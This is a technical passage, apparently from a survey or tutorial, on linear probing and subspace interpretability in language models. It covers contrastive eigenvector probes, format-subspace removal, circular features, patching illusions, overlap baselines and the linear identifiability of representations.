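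Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, explain why prominence matters so much. On five datasets where CCS works well, leaving out the consistency loss lowered accuracy by at most six percentage points, but leaving out the confidence loss lowered it to 60–70%. The confidence loss rewards large scores, which pulls θ towards directions of high variance. Their replacement has no random starting point. If the rows of X⁺ and X⁻ are the centred activations, they compute the eigenvectors of

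X⁺ᵀX⁻ + X⁻ᵀX⁺

The most negative eigenvalues belong to directions along which the two members of a pair take opposite values. If the pairs differ in only one respect, one eigenvalue should stand out. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, two stood out. The leading direction tracked whether the proposed answer was pleasant or unpleasant, and the next one predicted the correct answer with 70% accuracy. Schouten and Bloem could tell from the eigenvalues, without labels, that the pairs differed in more than one respect, but they had to read examples to recognise sentiment and use labels to find out which direction tracked truth.

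*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each one separately, which would remove the effect of "Banana" if the clusters matched the added word. The most prominent remaining difference may still not be truth. Where people know the answers, using labels may also be easier. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) uses fifty labelled examples per task and reports much larger accuracy gains than with a label-free truth direction.

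### Removing what the instruction changes

Jang and colleagues use labels to find a readout and use their pairs to find what to remove from it, so the pairs don't need to single out truth.

Each input appears under five answer formats: Yes/No, True/False, A for correct and B for incorrect, the same letters reversed, and a full sentence. For each input, the researchers take the difference between every pair of formats. They also include the differences between plain and negated questions from two other tasks, which ask whether one statement follows from another (entailment) and whether a response is safe. They centre each set of differences, stack the sets and run an SVD. To choose the rank, they estimate the subspace separately on two halves of the data and keep the largest number of dimensions for which every principal angle between the two estimates has a cosine of at least 0.95. The median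 rank is eight.

A simplified model shows why removing these directions can help. Let s be +1 if the model judges an answer correct and −1 otherwise. Suppose the activation contains this judgment along a direction c and also the word the model is about to say along a perpendicular direction y:

"Is it correct?": h = s·c + s·y

"Is it incorrect?": h = s·c − s·y

The difference is 2s·y, so the SVD returns y. A readout fitted on the ordinary question points along c + y. On the negated question, it gives s(‖c‖² − ‖y‖²), which is zero if c and y are equally long and has the wrong sign if y is longer. With y removed, the readout gives s‖c‖² on both questions.

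Two of the measurements are consistent with this explanation. About half of the readout's squared length lay in the removed subspace. For Qwen2.5-14B on trivia questions, removing the subspace raised the AUROC on the negated question from 0.174, far worse than guessing, to 0.829.

The table gives average AUROCs for fourteen combinations of model and dataset. The researchers used none of these four conditions to find the subspace.

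| Condition | Readout | Readout after removal | Readout fitted on this condition | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated question | 0.650 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.665 |
| "No" means correct | 0.640 | 0.781 | 0.805 | 0.617 |
| "False" means correct | 0.665 | 0.787 | 0.803 | 0.593 |
| "0" means correct | 0.787 | 0.809 | 0.810 | 0.769 |

The readout was already consistent across seven ordinary formats, at 0.79–0.82, and the removal changed it by at most 0.013. The benefit comes when an answer's meaning is reversed, and it was larger still on the other two tasks. On negated questions, the entailment readout had an AUROC of 0.504 before the removal and 0.827 after it, while the safety readout improved from 0.480 to 0.891.

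The result depends on which pairs are used. The AUROC on the negated correctness question was 0.733 with only the five answer formats and 0.801 with only the negation pairs from the other tasks. So the researchers had to know to vary the prompts by reversing their meaning. They could not have learned this from PCA, because the leading principal components contained about 99% of the readout's squared length, and removing them made the readout worse on the negated question.

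Simpler methods also get most of the benefit. Halfway through the models, the readout scored 0.783 on the negated question with nothing removed, because the disruption arises in later layers. A readout trained on labelled examples from two formats, A/B and its reverse, scored 0.794 at the final layer. Using the subspace avoids the need to label examples in a second format, but the readout is not much more accurate than with these alternatives.

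In one variant, the researchers fitted and scored the readout on the model's own Yes/No answers to the ordinary question instead of benchmark labels. They then tried to predict those answers from activations recorded under the negated question. The median AUROC was 0.354 before the removal and 0.925 after it. This variant needs no human labels, but a readout fitted to the model's answers will reproduce the model's mistakes.

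When the model's answers to the two questions contradicted each other, the readout still predicted the answer to the ordinary question with an AUROC of 0.953. Jang and colleagues conclude that the model kept its judgment but failed to express it. At the least, the residual stream still contained the information behind the ordinary answer.

### A direction from the concept's own name

A J-lens vector represents a word by its average effect on later output. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, use the activation that the word itself produces. They argue that the architecture of transformers makes this possible:

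1. Attention copies information out of the stream through a linear map, and the unembedding is linear too.
2. The model applies the same matrices at every position of every text.
3. Suppose a fixed linear readout w recovers a feature through one of these maps, so that w · h depends only on the feature's value, whatever the context.
4. Two contexts with the same value can then differ only at right angles to w. The part of the activation that matters to the readout therefore lies in a subspace that doesn't change with context.
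5. A word such as "France" expresses its feature in the purest form, so its activation points along the feature's direction.

The first two premises hold for standard transformers. The argument depends mainly on the third, which assumes that a fixed linear readout can recover the feature. The architecture ensures that a linear map reads the same directions in every context, but not that the model passes any particular feature through such a map. Feed-forward networks and the computation of attention weights are nonlinear, which Saurez and colleagues acknowledge as a limit.

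The proof of step 4 also wrongly assumes that there is only one way to split each activation h into a relevant part and a remainder perpendicular to w. For example, if w = (1, 0) and h = (2, 3), the relevant part could be (2, 0) or (2, 1). Requiring the relevant part to lie along w makes the split unique, but then the theorem's subspace is just the line through w.

Step 5 conflates the direction that best reads a feature with the direction along which an activation moves when the feature changes. Schouten and Bloem distinguish the two. Suppose the concept of France adds (1, 0) to the stream and an unrelated feature of varying strength adds (1, 1). A readout that ignores the unrelated feature must point along (1, −1), 45° away from (1, 0). The theorem concerns (1, −1), but the word "France" supplies a direction closer to (1, 0), so experiments are needed to determine whether class words work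 in practice.

Saurez and colleagues tested four models on eight tasks. In each task, sentences such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower" describe a class without naming it. The researchers recorded the output of a single attention head for every class word and subtracted the average over the class words to get a direction for each class. They then assigned each sentence to the class whose direction gave the highest projection. The table shows the accuracy of the best head.

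| Task | Chance | LLaMA3-8B | Llama3.2-3B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 Small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 17% | 84% | 72% | 76% | 25% |
| Countries | 20% | 83% | 80% | 81% | 38% |
| Cartoon characters | 17% | 54% | 44% | 47% | 21% |
| Authors | 17% | 63% | 54% | 46% | 20% |
| Languages | 17% | 89% | 92% | 98% | 88% |
| Emotions | 17% | 52% | 47% | 50% | 17% |
| Fruits | 25% | 59% | 61% | 65% | 34% |
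| Companies | 25% | 80% | 75% | 79% | 29% |

Finding the directions requires no labels, but picking the best head does. LLaMA3-8B has 1,024 heads, so the highest score among them overstates what someone without labels could expect. Comparing results across all heads avoids this problem. On four of the tasks, the class word was closer on average to sentences about its own class than to sentences about other classes in 86–98% of heads. This is good evidence that names and descriptions share a direction, though it is a weaker result than classifying each sentence correctly.

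GPT-2 Small is a counterexample. Its best head identified emotions no better than chance, but scoring each emotion word by the probability the model gave it after the sentence reached 49.8%. Those probabilities come from the unembedding, which is linear. So the model passed information about emotions through a linear map, even though the direction could not be found from the class words.

Saurez and colleagues also trained a small transformer on division modulo 97, with a nonlinear network in place of the linear unembedding. The model reached about 95% accuracy, but a linear probe on its final activations reached only about 20%. With some random initializations, the model arranged the numbers in circles, and the probe succeeded in those runs. This supports the conditional form of the theorem, in which a feature has to be linearly readable only if a linear map reads it.

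### Features on circles

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels and colleagues found the days of the week arranged in a circle inside GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They also showed that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to compute sums like "two days after Monday".

A circle is compatible with linear readouts. Place day k at the point

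(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7)

and give each day j a readout that points at its own place on the circle. The score of readout j on day k is cos(2π(k − j)/7), which is highest when j equals k. Seven linear readouts can thus identify every day within a plane.

For such a feature, the theorem still establishes that a linear map reads the same directions in every context. It also gives an upper limit of K − 1 dimensions for a feature with K separable values. This limit is six for the weekdays, although the circle needs only two. But the theorem doesn't determine the feature's shape inside the subspace or show that points between two days mean anything. It also can't show that the model adds days by a linear map, since adding two angles involves products of their sines and cosines.

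Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found little support for Engels and colleagues' idea that the circle might represent time continuously, with the evening of one day lying slightly towards the next. They fitted a smooth closed curve through the average activations for the seven weekdays in Llama-3.1-8B and moved the activation along it in equal steps at layer 2. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between weekdays. At layer 28 the change was smoother, probably because little computation remains after it.

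They then looked for inputs that would fill the gaps:

- With prompts such as "It was {time} on {day}", 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane. The shifts within it were at most 6.3°, compared with 44–60° between neighbouring days, and "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.
- Pushing an activation halfway to the next day moved the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours. A push of the same length along the part of the early–late difference outside the curve moved it by one to two hours.
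- Sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" mostly produced activations close to one of the two days. With the odds even, these lay 21–27% nearer the centre.

The seven weekdays therefore behave like directions from a shared centre, with distance from the centre representing certainty. This is close to how Saurez and colleagues describe a feature, as a fixed direction with varying strength. However, weekdays are discrete, so a continuous quantity such as colour may behave differently.

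Premise 3 holds less well on ordinary web text. Activations for the same weekday were scattered by 0.65 times the circle's radius, while neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. Gupta and colleagues replaced the weekday in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions from each one. The scatter fell to 0.23 radii. So the context shifts all seven days together, and a fixed readout confined to this plane would often give the wrong day. A readout that also used the rest of the stream might correct for the shift.

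### Separating straight parts from curved ones

Mackey and colleagues propose a way to tell the two kinds of feature apart without knowing what either represents. Their method uses the tangent space, the set of directions that run along the surface where real activations lie. If a concept adds a·c to the stream and its strength a can vary, c is one of those directions, so projecting the activation onto the tangent space keeps a·c. A point on a circle around the origin can only move at right angles to its own position, so the projection removes its position vector.

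For example, let an activation combine a circle in the first two dimensions with an ordinary feature in the third:

h = (cos θ, sin θ, a)

Changing θ moves h along (−sin θ, cos θ, 0), and changing a moves it along (0, 0, 1). Projecting h onto these two directions gives the straight part, (0, 0, a), and leaves the curved part, (cos θ, sin θ, 0). The two directions span the tangent space, which turns as θ changes, so this differs from projecting every activation onto one fixed subspace.

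Mackey and colleagues tested the idea on the 16-dimensional network mentioned earlier, which they had trained both to add two numbers modulo 53 and to reproduce a list of eight numbers, only two of them non-zero. The network represented the sum on two circles, which took up four dimensions, and the list in eight others. When the team kept only the tangent part of each activation, the network still reproduced the list almost perfectly, but its addition fell to chance. When they kept only the remainder, addition was unaffected, but the network reproduced the list much less accurately. The final layer reads the sum linearly, so the invariant-subspace theorem applies. Its limit for 53 possible answers is 52 dimensions, and the network needed four.

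The test was favourable because sixteen dimensions left room to keep the two jobs perpendicular and the circles were nearly perfect. Mackey and colleagues warn that other curves may lie partly in the tangent space. The weekdays probably would, because their distance from the centre depends on certainty. The tangent space would then include movement towards or away from the centre, so the projection would keep much of the weekday and wrongly treat it as linear. The projection could also make the reverse error and discard a concept that lies on a line, if that concept always appears at the same strength and so contributes no direction of movement.

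In Qwen-2.5 7B, OLMo-2 7B and LLaMA-3.2 3B, the researchers applied the J-lens separately to the tangent part and the remainder, and checked how high it ranked a concept that the model should have been representing. Averaged over six sets of prompts, the median rank in Qwen improved from 462 with the whole activation to 137 with only the tangent part, and worsened to 9,609 with only the remainder. The tangent part also gave better average ranks than the whole activation in the other two models, but in OLMo the concept reached the top ten less often (42% of the time, down from 51%).

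Intermediate results in arithmetic were the exception. In OLMo, the remainder alone gave better ranks than the whole activation, while in LLaMA each part alone did worse than the two together. One would expect this if these models represent numbers partly on curves. However, the estimate of the tangent space in OLMo may be poor, since it had almost nothing in common with a second estimate based on neighbouring activations.

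## What overlap and interventions can prove about a subspace

Suppose a researcher finds a direction in the residual stream along which harmful requests score higher than harmless ones. It is tempting to say that the model "represents harm" there, but that phrase combines several claims that need different evidence:

- Information about harm is present along the direction. A readout that works on new prompts shows this.
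- The model uses that information. Showing this takes an intervention, or at least the model's gradients.
- No other direction would do as well. To show this, someone has to remove the direction and look for others.
- The direction does a different job from another one, such as a direction for refusal. Changing each direction should then affect its own task and leave the other task alone.

Researchers often support the claim of separate jobs with the angle between two subspaces, so it helps to know what angle chance would produce.

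### How much overlap to expect by chance

For random subspaces, the mean squared cosine of the principal angles, ‖EᵀF‖²/k, averages k/d, because on average a fraction k/d of the squared length of each column of E lies in F. For k = 20 and d = 4,096, the average is 0.0049, or a typical angle of 86°.

The overlap between random pairs varies little around this value, with a standard deviation of about √2/d, or 0.0003. An overlap of 0.006 is therefore more than three standard deviations above chance, although the subspaces still share almost nothing. The average can also be low when the subspaces share a direction exactly. If two 20-dimensional subspaces have one direction in common and are otherwise perpendicular, the overlap is only 0.05. The individual angles reveal the shared direction because the smallest is 0°, compared with about 82° for random subspaces.

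The formula k/d treats all directions as equally likely, so it underestimates the overlap expected by chance. If two methods both pick directions from the 200 components with the most variance, chance alone gives an overlap of 20/200 = 0.1. Running the same method on shuffled labels, or drawing random subspaces from the directions in which activations vary, gives a fairer baseline.

### Perpendicular subspaces can hold the same information

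Let an activation have two coordinates that always hold the same number:

h = (s, s), with s = +1 or −1

The two coordinate axes are perpendicular, so their overlap is zero, yet their contents are perfectly correlated. Contents can also be uncorrelated even when their directions are not perpendicular. If the coordinates are instead independent, with variances 1 and 4, readouts along (1, 1) and (4, −1) have a covariance of 1·4 − 4·1 = 0, although the directions are 59° apart.

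If two axes are orthogonal, changing the activation along one does not change the readout along the other at that layer. Later blocks can still combine the two.

In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2026) found nearly perpendicular subspaces with related contents in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. At every layer, they trained a "knowledge" probe to predict the correct option and a "prediction" probe to predict the option the model would choose. When a question has four options, the weights of each probe span a subspace of at most three dimensions.

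Between the middle and late layers, the mean principal angle rose from 60–80° to nearly 90°, about the same as for random subspaces (88.7°). The CKA of the activations' projections onto the two subspaces measures whether both arrange the examples in a similar way. It stayed between 0.4 and 0.8, compared with at most about 0.2 for random subspaces. In the example with h = (s, s), the angle would be 90° and the CKA would be 1.

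The angles between the probes are weaker evidence than they appear for Park and colleagues' conclusion that the model routes knowledge and prediction along separate directions. For one of the benchmarks, TruthfulQA, the training set has fewer examples (2,208) than Llama has dimensions (4,096), so the data don't fully determine each probe's weights. This could increase the angle between any two probes. Training two knowledge probes on separate halves of the data would show how large the angle is when the signal is the same.

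They also intervened at six layers of Llama, setting the coordinates in the prediction subspace to ten times those in the knowledge subspace. This raised accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, so the prediction subspace can influence the answer. The result doesn't show that the model itself reads the knowledge subspace, because the intervention copied the knowledge coordinates into the prediction subspace.

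*Polar probe linearly decodes semantic structures from LLMs* (Diego-Simón, Orhan and colleagues, 2026) measured the overlap between subspaces for different subjects in Llama 3 8B. The model read descriptions of spatial layouts, the order of variables, family trees, metro maps, and people who help or follow each other. For each subject, the researchers learned a projection in which the distance between two items shows whether they are related, and the direction from one to the other shows how they are related.

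The directions for the five subjects overlapped little, except for those for spatial layouts and the order of variables, which overlapped with each other. Diego-Simón and colleagues call this consistent with superposition, but the model might equally use one direction for order of any kind, whether "greater than" or "above". Steering along the direction for the order of variables and checking whether answers about layouts change would help decide between these explanations.

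In their steering experiment, pushing the correct item's activation along a relation's direction in the middle layers made the correct answer more likely, and pushing it the opposite way made that answer less likely. This shows that the directions can influence answers, though the researchers compared the two signs with each other rather than with random directions.

Both studies needed labels to find their subspaces. Park and colleagues used the correct options and the model's choices, while Diego-Simón and colleagues used the graphs of relations behind each description. Comparing the subspaces takes no further labels, but the comparison depends on how well the probes fit. Huang and Hahn's patching experiment on Qwen2.5-1.5B is better evidence of separate functions than the angle from either study, because one subspace affected recall of stored facts and another affected only copying from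 the context.

### Information that is present but not used

A model may never use information that a probe can read. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that recorded activations and outputs don't in general determine what an intervention will do. Suppose every activation has the form (s, 0), and compare two models:

F₁(h) = h₁

F₂(h) = h₁ + 5h₂

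Two models can give the same output on every recorded activation but respond differently when we change an activation. For example, adding (0, 1) might leave the first model's output the same and raise the second's by 5. No statistic computed from the recordings could predict which will happen, but the model's gradient can, at least for small changes.

Guo and colleagues tested this on sparse autoencoder features in models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families. When ablating a single feature changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91–97% of cases, while a linear probe did so in only 17–35%. The probe did worse than guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token, while the ablation changed earlier tokens too. If a feature is inactive at the last token, the probe predicts no change.

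In one example, Gemma-2-9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with *Turkish* with probability 0.349. Ablating the feature that ranked first on activation statistics hardly changed that probability. Ablating the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, although this changed the activation only a quarter as much. The researchers chose this example after seeing their overall results.

Interventions also differ in what they test. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, studied how models represent whether an answer is correct, and used three:

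- Steering along a labelled "correctness" direction tests whether the direction can affect the output. In Qwen2-7B, it shifted the rate of false answers by 9.1 percentage points.
- Erasing the subspace tests whether something depends on it. After erasure, a probe could no longer tell correct answers from incorrect ones.
- Swapping a learned subspace between correct and incorrect examples tests how few dimensions are enough to flip the prediction. Five or fewer sufficed.

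Cho and colleagues conclude from the erasure that the subspace is necessary, but the erasure shows only that it is necessary for the probe. To show that it is necessary for the model, they would have to measure the model's own answers after the erasure.

### The patching illusion

Patching a subspace from one run into another seems to show directly whether the model uses it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show that it can mislead. Their example is a tiny network that copies a number x from input to output:

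h = (x, 0, x)

output = 2h₂ + h₃

The third coordinate carries the number. The first also contains it, but the output ignores that coordinate. The second would affect the output, but it is always zero. Now run the network on x = 1, which gives h = (1, 0, 1), and patch in the component along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2 from a run on x = 5:

(v · (5, 0, 5) − v · (1, 0, 1)) v = (4/√2) v = (2, 2, 0)

The patched activation is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch works perfectly, even though v has no component along the coordinate that carries the number. The difference between the two runs along v comes from the inert first coordinate, and the patch adds half of that coordinate's difference to the dormant second coordinate, where it affects the output. Patching the first coordinate alone gives (5, 0, 1), and patching the second alone gives (1, 0, 1), so the output is 1 in both cases.

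To find an example in a real model, Makelov and colleagues gave GPT-2 Small unfinished sentences, such as one in which Mary and John go to a store and John then hands a bottle of milk to someone. The model completes this one with *Mary*. They looked for a direction that encodes which name comes first, using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a subspace by gradient descent until patching it has the desired effect. They searched the hidden neurons of the eighth feed-forward layer and the residual stream after that layer.

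They then split each direction into a part that affects later computation and a part that doesn't. The table shows the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each patch removed. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

| What they patched | Feed-forward neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that is read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
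| Only the part that is ignored | 0% | 13.9% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

As in the toy network, intervening on the direction among the feed-forward neurons had a much stronger effect than intervening on its active part or on the whole layer. Makelov and colleagues could also find a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random matrices, so a strong effect in this layer is no evidence that the model learned to use the information.

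The direction found in the residual stream passed the test. Part of the reason is that a feed-forward layer's 3,072 neurons write to a stream of 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of the dimensions in their activation space have no effect, whereas every direction in the stream affects some later component. Information about the last token also can't bypass the residual stream at that position, but it can bypass a feed-forward layer. In the table, "read" refers to the 192 dimensions used by the three attention heads known to matter most for this task. A random direction would have half its length in that space, and the direction found had 91%.

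### The published reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) reject the word "illusion". They point out that activations normally vary along directions that the next matrix maps to zero, so a good direction can have a component along them.

They illustrate this with the toy network's third coordinate, (0, 0, 1). The part of it that affects the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with this shorter vector preserves only 20% of the effect, giving an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the direction that carries the number.

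The 20% figure comes from using a vector of length less than one. Makelov and colleagues rescale each part to length one, which Wu and colleagues say would make the discrepancy larger. But patching along the rescaled vector, (0, 2, 1)/√5, gives exactly 5, so the third coordinate passes. The misleading direction v also passes, because a network with a single output has only one direction to read, so the active part of v points the same way. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that splitting a direction can't separate good directions from misleading ones in this network, but for a different reason than the one they give.

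Critics of the GPT-2 result object that the feed-forward direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, which they regard as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components can contribute to the same behavior, so one that removes half the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer alone. The objection also doesn't apply to the directions they found in GPT-2 XL, which changed which fact the model gave even though patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

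Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a mechanism. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden coordinates would make v the carrier and turn the original carrier into a mixture. In a transformer, such a rotation would have to mix a feed-forward layer with the stream that bypasses it, and they consider that mixing unnatural. Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

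### Comparing a part with the whole

As a control, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, patch the whole activation at the same place, which doesn't require deciding which part of a direction is dormant. This involves no training, so it measures what the network itself transmits.

For small changes, let Δ be the difference between the two activations and w the gradient of the output. Patching along a unit direction d changes the output by

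(d · Δ)(d · w)

while patching everything changes it by Δ · w. The effects of perpendicular directions that span the space add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest moves the output back.

Take Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1). The whole patch has no effect. The direction halfway between them, (1, 1)/√2, has an effect of ½, and the perpendicular direction (1, −1)/√2 has an effect of −½. This is the patching illusion in two dimensions. If Δ and w are at an angle θ below 90°, the best single direction has

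½(1 + 1/cos θ)

times the effect of the whole. That is 1.5 times at 60° and 3.4 times at 80°.

DAS usually rewards larger effects, so it tends to find directions that produce them. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, patching a DAS direction in the final residual-stream vector changed the model's verdict on film reviews three times as much as patching the whole vector did. Across fourteen models, most of the excess in that final vector disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the direction to match the effect of patching the whole vector. GPT-2's residual-stream direction beat the whole stream by 17 percentage points, but on this account that margin is not evidence in the direction's favour.

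Matching the whole isn't proof either. In the toy network, patching all three coordinates gives 5, and so does v. The whole-state control exposes v only if one tests the first two coordinates as a component of their own, since patching both gives (5, 0, 1) and an output of 1. A convincing intervention therefore needs further controls:

- Use random subspaces of the same dimension, and rescale the change to the same length. A random 20-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream contains only about 7% of the length of a typical difference between activations, so an unscaled control is almost bound to look harmless. For steering, Cho and colleagues used a random direction and its component perpendicular to the correctness direction, both normalised.
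- Patch each part of the subspace separately, including the parts that later matrices read strongly and weakly.
- Check that the altered activations stay within their usual range. In the toy network, v sets the second coordinate to 2, a value it never has. Patching the third coordinate gives (1, 0, 5), which is also a new combination, but each coordinate keeps a value it could normally have. Strong steering and double-strength swaps of J-lens vectors need this check as well.

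### Several directions for one distinction

A direction can pass all these tests without being unique. For example, if h = (s, s), readouts along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) all recover s perfectly. Which one a probe finds depends on how it was fitted.

Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, measured how much a fitted direction depends on the fitting procedure. He used labelled prompts to fit directions that separate harmful from harmless requests in four small instruction-tuned models. One procedure took the highest value of each coordinate over the prompt's tokens, and the other used only the last token. At the same layer, the two procedures gave directions that were 73° apart on average.

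The fitting algorithms also differed slightly, but in a related comparison that difference alone accounted for only about 9°. Both directions separated the prompts with average AUROCs of 0.99, and with AUROCs of 0.98 and 0.94 when applied to the other procedure's activations.

Removing the last-token direction and fitting a new one changed the AUROC by at most 0.02 when the activations came from the highest-value procedure. Llorente-Saguer concludes that probing finds a direction suited to a particular procedure and doesn't isolate a unique feature.

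The 73° angle doesn't prove that one activation contains two directions for harm, because the two procedures use different vectors. Taking the maximum of each coordinate across tokens can produce a vector that occurs at no token. The two directions might also belong to different features. Earlier researchers used the last-token procedure to find a direction that controls refusal, and removing that direction from the models' weights barely changed how well harmful prompts could be detected.

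A second fit on the same last-token activations gives more direct evidence. With the original direction removed, a new direction at right angles to it still reached an average AUROC of 0.78. For the highest-value procedure on plain prompts, the equivalent average was 0.60, so the first direction held most of the linearly readable information in that case.

To show that the model depends on a particular subspace, a researcher would also have to remove it and see the model fail at the task. If the model still succeeds, it may have been using the subspace anyway, because normally inactive components sometimes take over after an ablation. If it fails, the result identifies the subspace but not the axes within it, since any rotation of the axes would span the same space. Cho and colleagues therefore assign no meaning to the individual components of their correctness subspace.

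## Why two models' subspaces are hard to compare

Suppose researchers find an eight-dimensional subspace with the same function in each of two separately trained models of width 4,096. The principal angles between the two subspaces will probably all be above 80°, as they would be for random subspaces. This could happen even if one model were an exact copy of the other expressed in different coordinates, because the coordinates of a residual stream are partly arbitrary.

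### Rotating a small model

A toy model has a two-dimensional stream and no normalisation. An input token starts the stream at (2, 0). One neuron reads the first coordinate and adds half of it to the second, so the final vector is (2, 1). We then rotate the whole stream by 90°, which takes any vector (x, y) to (−y, x). To keep the model working, we rotate everything its parts write to the stream and every direction they read.

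| | Original | Rotated |
|---|---|---|
| Starting vector | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Direction the neuron reads | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| What the neuron adds | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Final vector | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) |
| Unembedding row for *yes* | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Unembedding row for *no* | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| Logits for *yes* and *no* | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |

Both models give *yes* a probability of 73%, and they would agree on any other input too. But the cosine between their rows for *yes* is zero. Adding the original model's *yes* direction to the rotated model's final vector would leave the *yes* logit unchanged and lower the *no* logit.

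We have no reason to expect the residual streams of two separately trained models to have the same orientation. Even if both have a privileged basis, we don't know which coordinate in one corresponds to which in the other.

### Rotations and other linear maps

We can change the residual stream's coordinates with any invertible matrix M, not just a rotation. If we replace h by Mh, multiply everything the parts write by M, and replace each reading matrix A by AM⁻¹, every part receives the same input as before, because AM⁻¹Mh = Ah.

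For example, let M take (x, y) to (x + y, y). The final vector (2, 1) becomes (3, 1), and the rows for *yes* and *no* become (1, −1) and (0, 1). The logits are still 2 and 1. But the angle between the starting vector and the neuron's contribution shrinks from 90° to 45°, and the angle between the two rows grows from 90° to 135°. So a general map changes angles *inside* the model, and changes them differently for activations and readouts.

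Normalisation rules out most of these maps. The map above makes the vector (2, 1) about 1.4 times as long but shortens (1, −1) by about 30%. RMSNorm would divide the two vectors by the wrong amounts, and no fixed matrix could correct both. A rotation preserves every length. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (Murphy and Brostow, 2026) shows that the matrix after an RMSNorm can absorb M only if M is a rotation or reflection, possibly times a constant. LayerNorm also allows shifts along (1, 1, …, 1), because it removes them.

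This holds only after folding the normalisation's gain into the next matrix, because otherwise the gain's entries would multiply the wrong coordinates after a rotation.

Murphy and Brostow's argument covers changes of coordinates within a given network, so their conclusion that a model's function determines the angles inside it is a little too strong. Two networks could compute the same function through different intermediate steps.

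Two short calculations show what survives. For a readout w, which becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀw under a general map,

((M⁻¹)ᵀw) · (Mh) = wᵀM⁻¹Mh = w · h

so the readout's value never changes. For two activations x and y and a rotation R,

(Rx) · (Ry) = xᵀRᵀRy = x · y

because RᵀR is the identity. A general M lacks this property, so it changes lengths and angles.

| Quantity | Rotation | General invertible map |
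|---|---|---|
| Value of a readout, with its weights adjusted | Same | Same |
| Dimension of a subspace, and whether two subspaces share a direction | Same | Same |
| Whether two differences between activations are parallel | Same | Same |
| Angles within the model, including principal angles | Same | Can change |
| Variances of principal components, participation ratio | Same | Can change |
| Which activations are nearest neighbours | Same | Can change |
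| Cosine with a fixed direction from another model | Can change | Can change |

Two directions with equal variance have a participation ratio of 2, but stretching one of them tenfold lowers it to 1.02. Ablation depends on angles, and a general linear map changes which vectors are perpendicular to the removed direction.

### What equal predictions determine

Two trained models aren't disguised copies of each other, so we also need to know how much their activations could differ if they made the same predictions. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the final activations can then differ only by an invertible linear map. Their theorem has three conditions:

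- Both models give every token the same probability after every text.
- Both have the same width d.
- There are d pairs of tokens whose differences in unembedding rows are linearly independent, in both models. This is the diversity condition, and it requires at least d + 1 tokens.

The proof is short. Let f(x) be the vector that the unembedding receives after text x. The softmax denominator cancels when we divide the probabilities of two tokens a and b, which leaves

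log [p(a|x) / p(b|x)] = (u_a − u_b) · f(x)

The left side is the same in both models, so the right side must be too. Stacking the d differences as the columns of a matrix L in one model and L′ in the other gives

Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), and so f′(x) = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ f(x)

The same matrix works for every text. If both models end in RMSNorm and we fold the gain into the unembedding, f(x) and f′(x) always have length √d, so the matrix must preserve the length of every activation that occurs. If the activations are varied enough, the matrix must be a rotation or reflection.

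Real pairs of models violate these conditions. In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) extended the theorem to models of different widths, and found that a linear map then relates only the parts of the activations that affect the predictions. For example, if a three-dimensional model's token rows all lie in a plane, its predictions can match a two-dimensional model's, while its third coordinate, perpendicular to the plane, can depend on the text in any way. They also proved that, under suitable conditions, certain linear properties hold in all models with the same predictions or in none. One such property is whether a flat boundary separates the activations for English texts from those for other texts when the model answers a question about the text's language.

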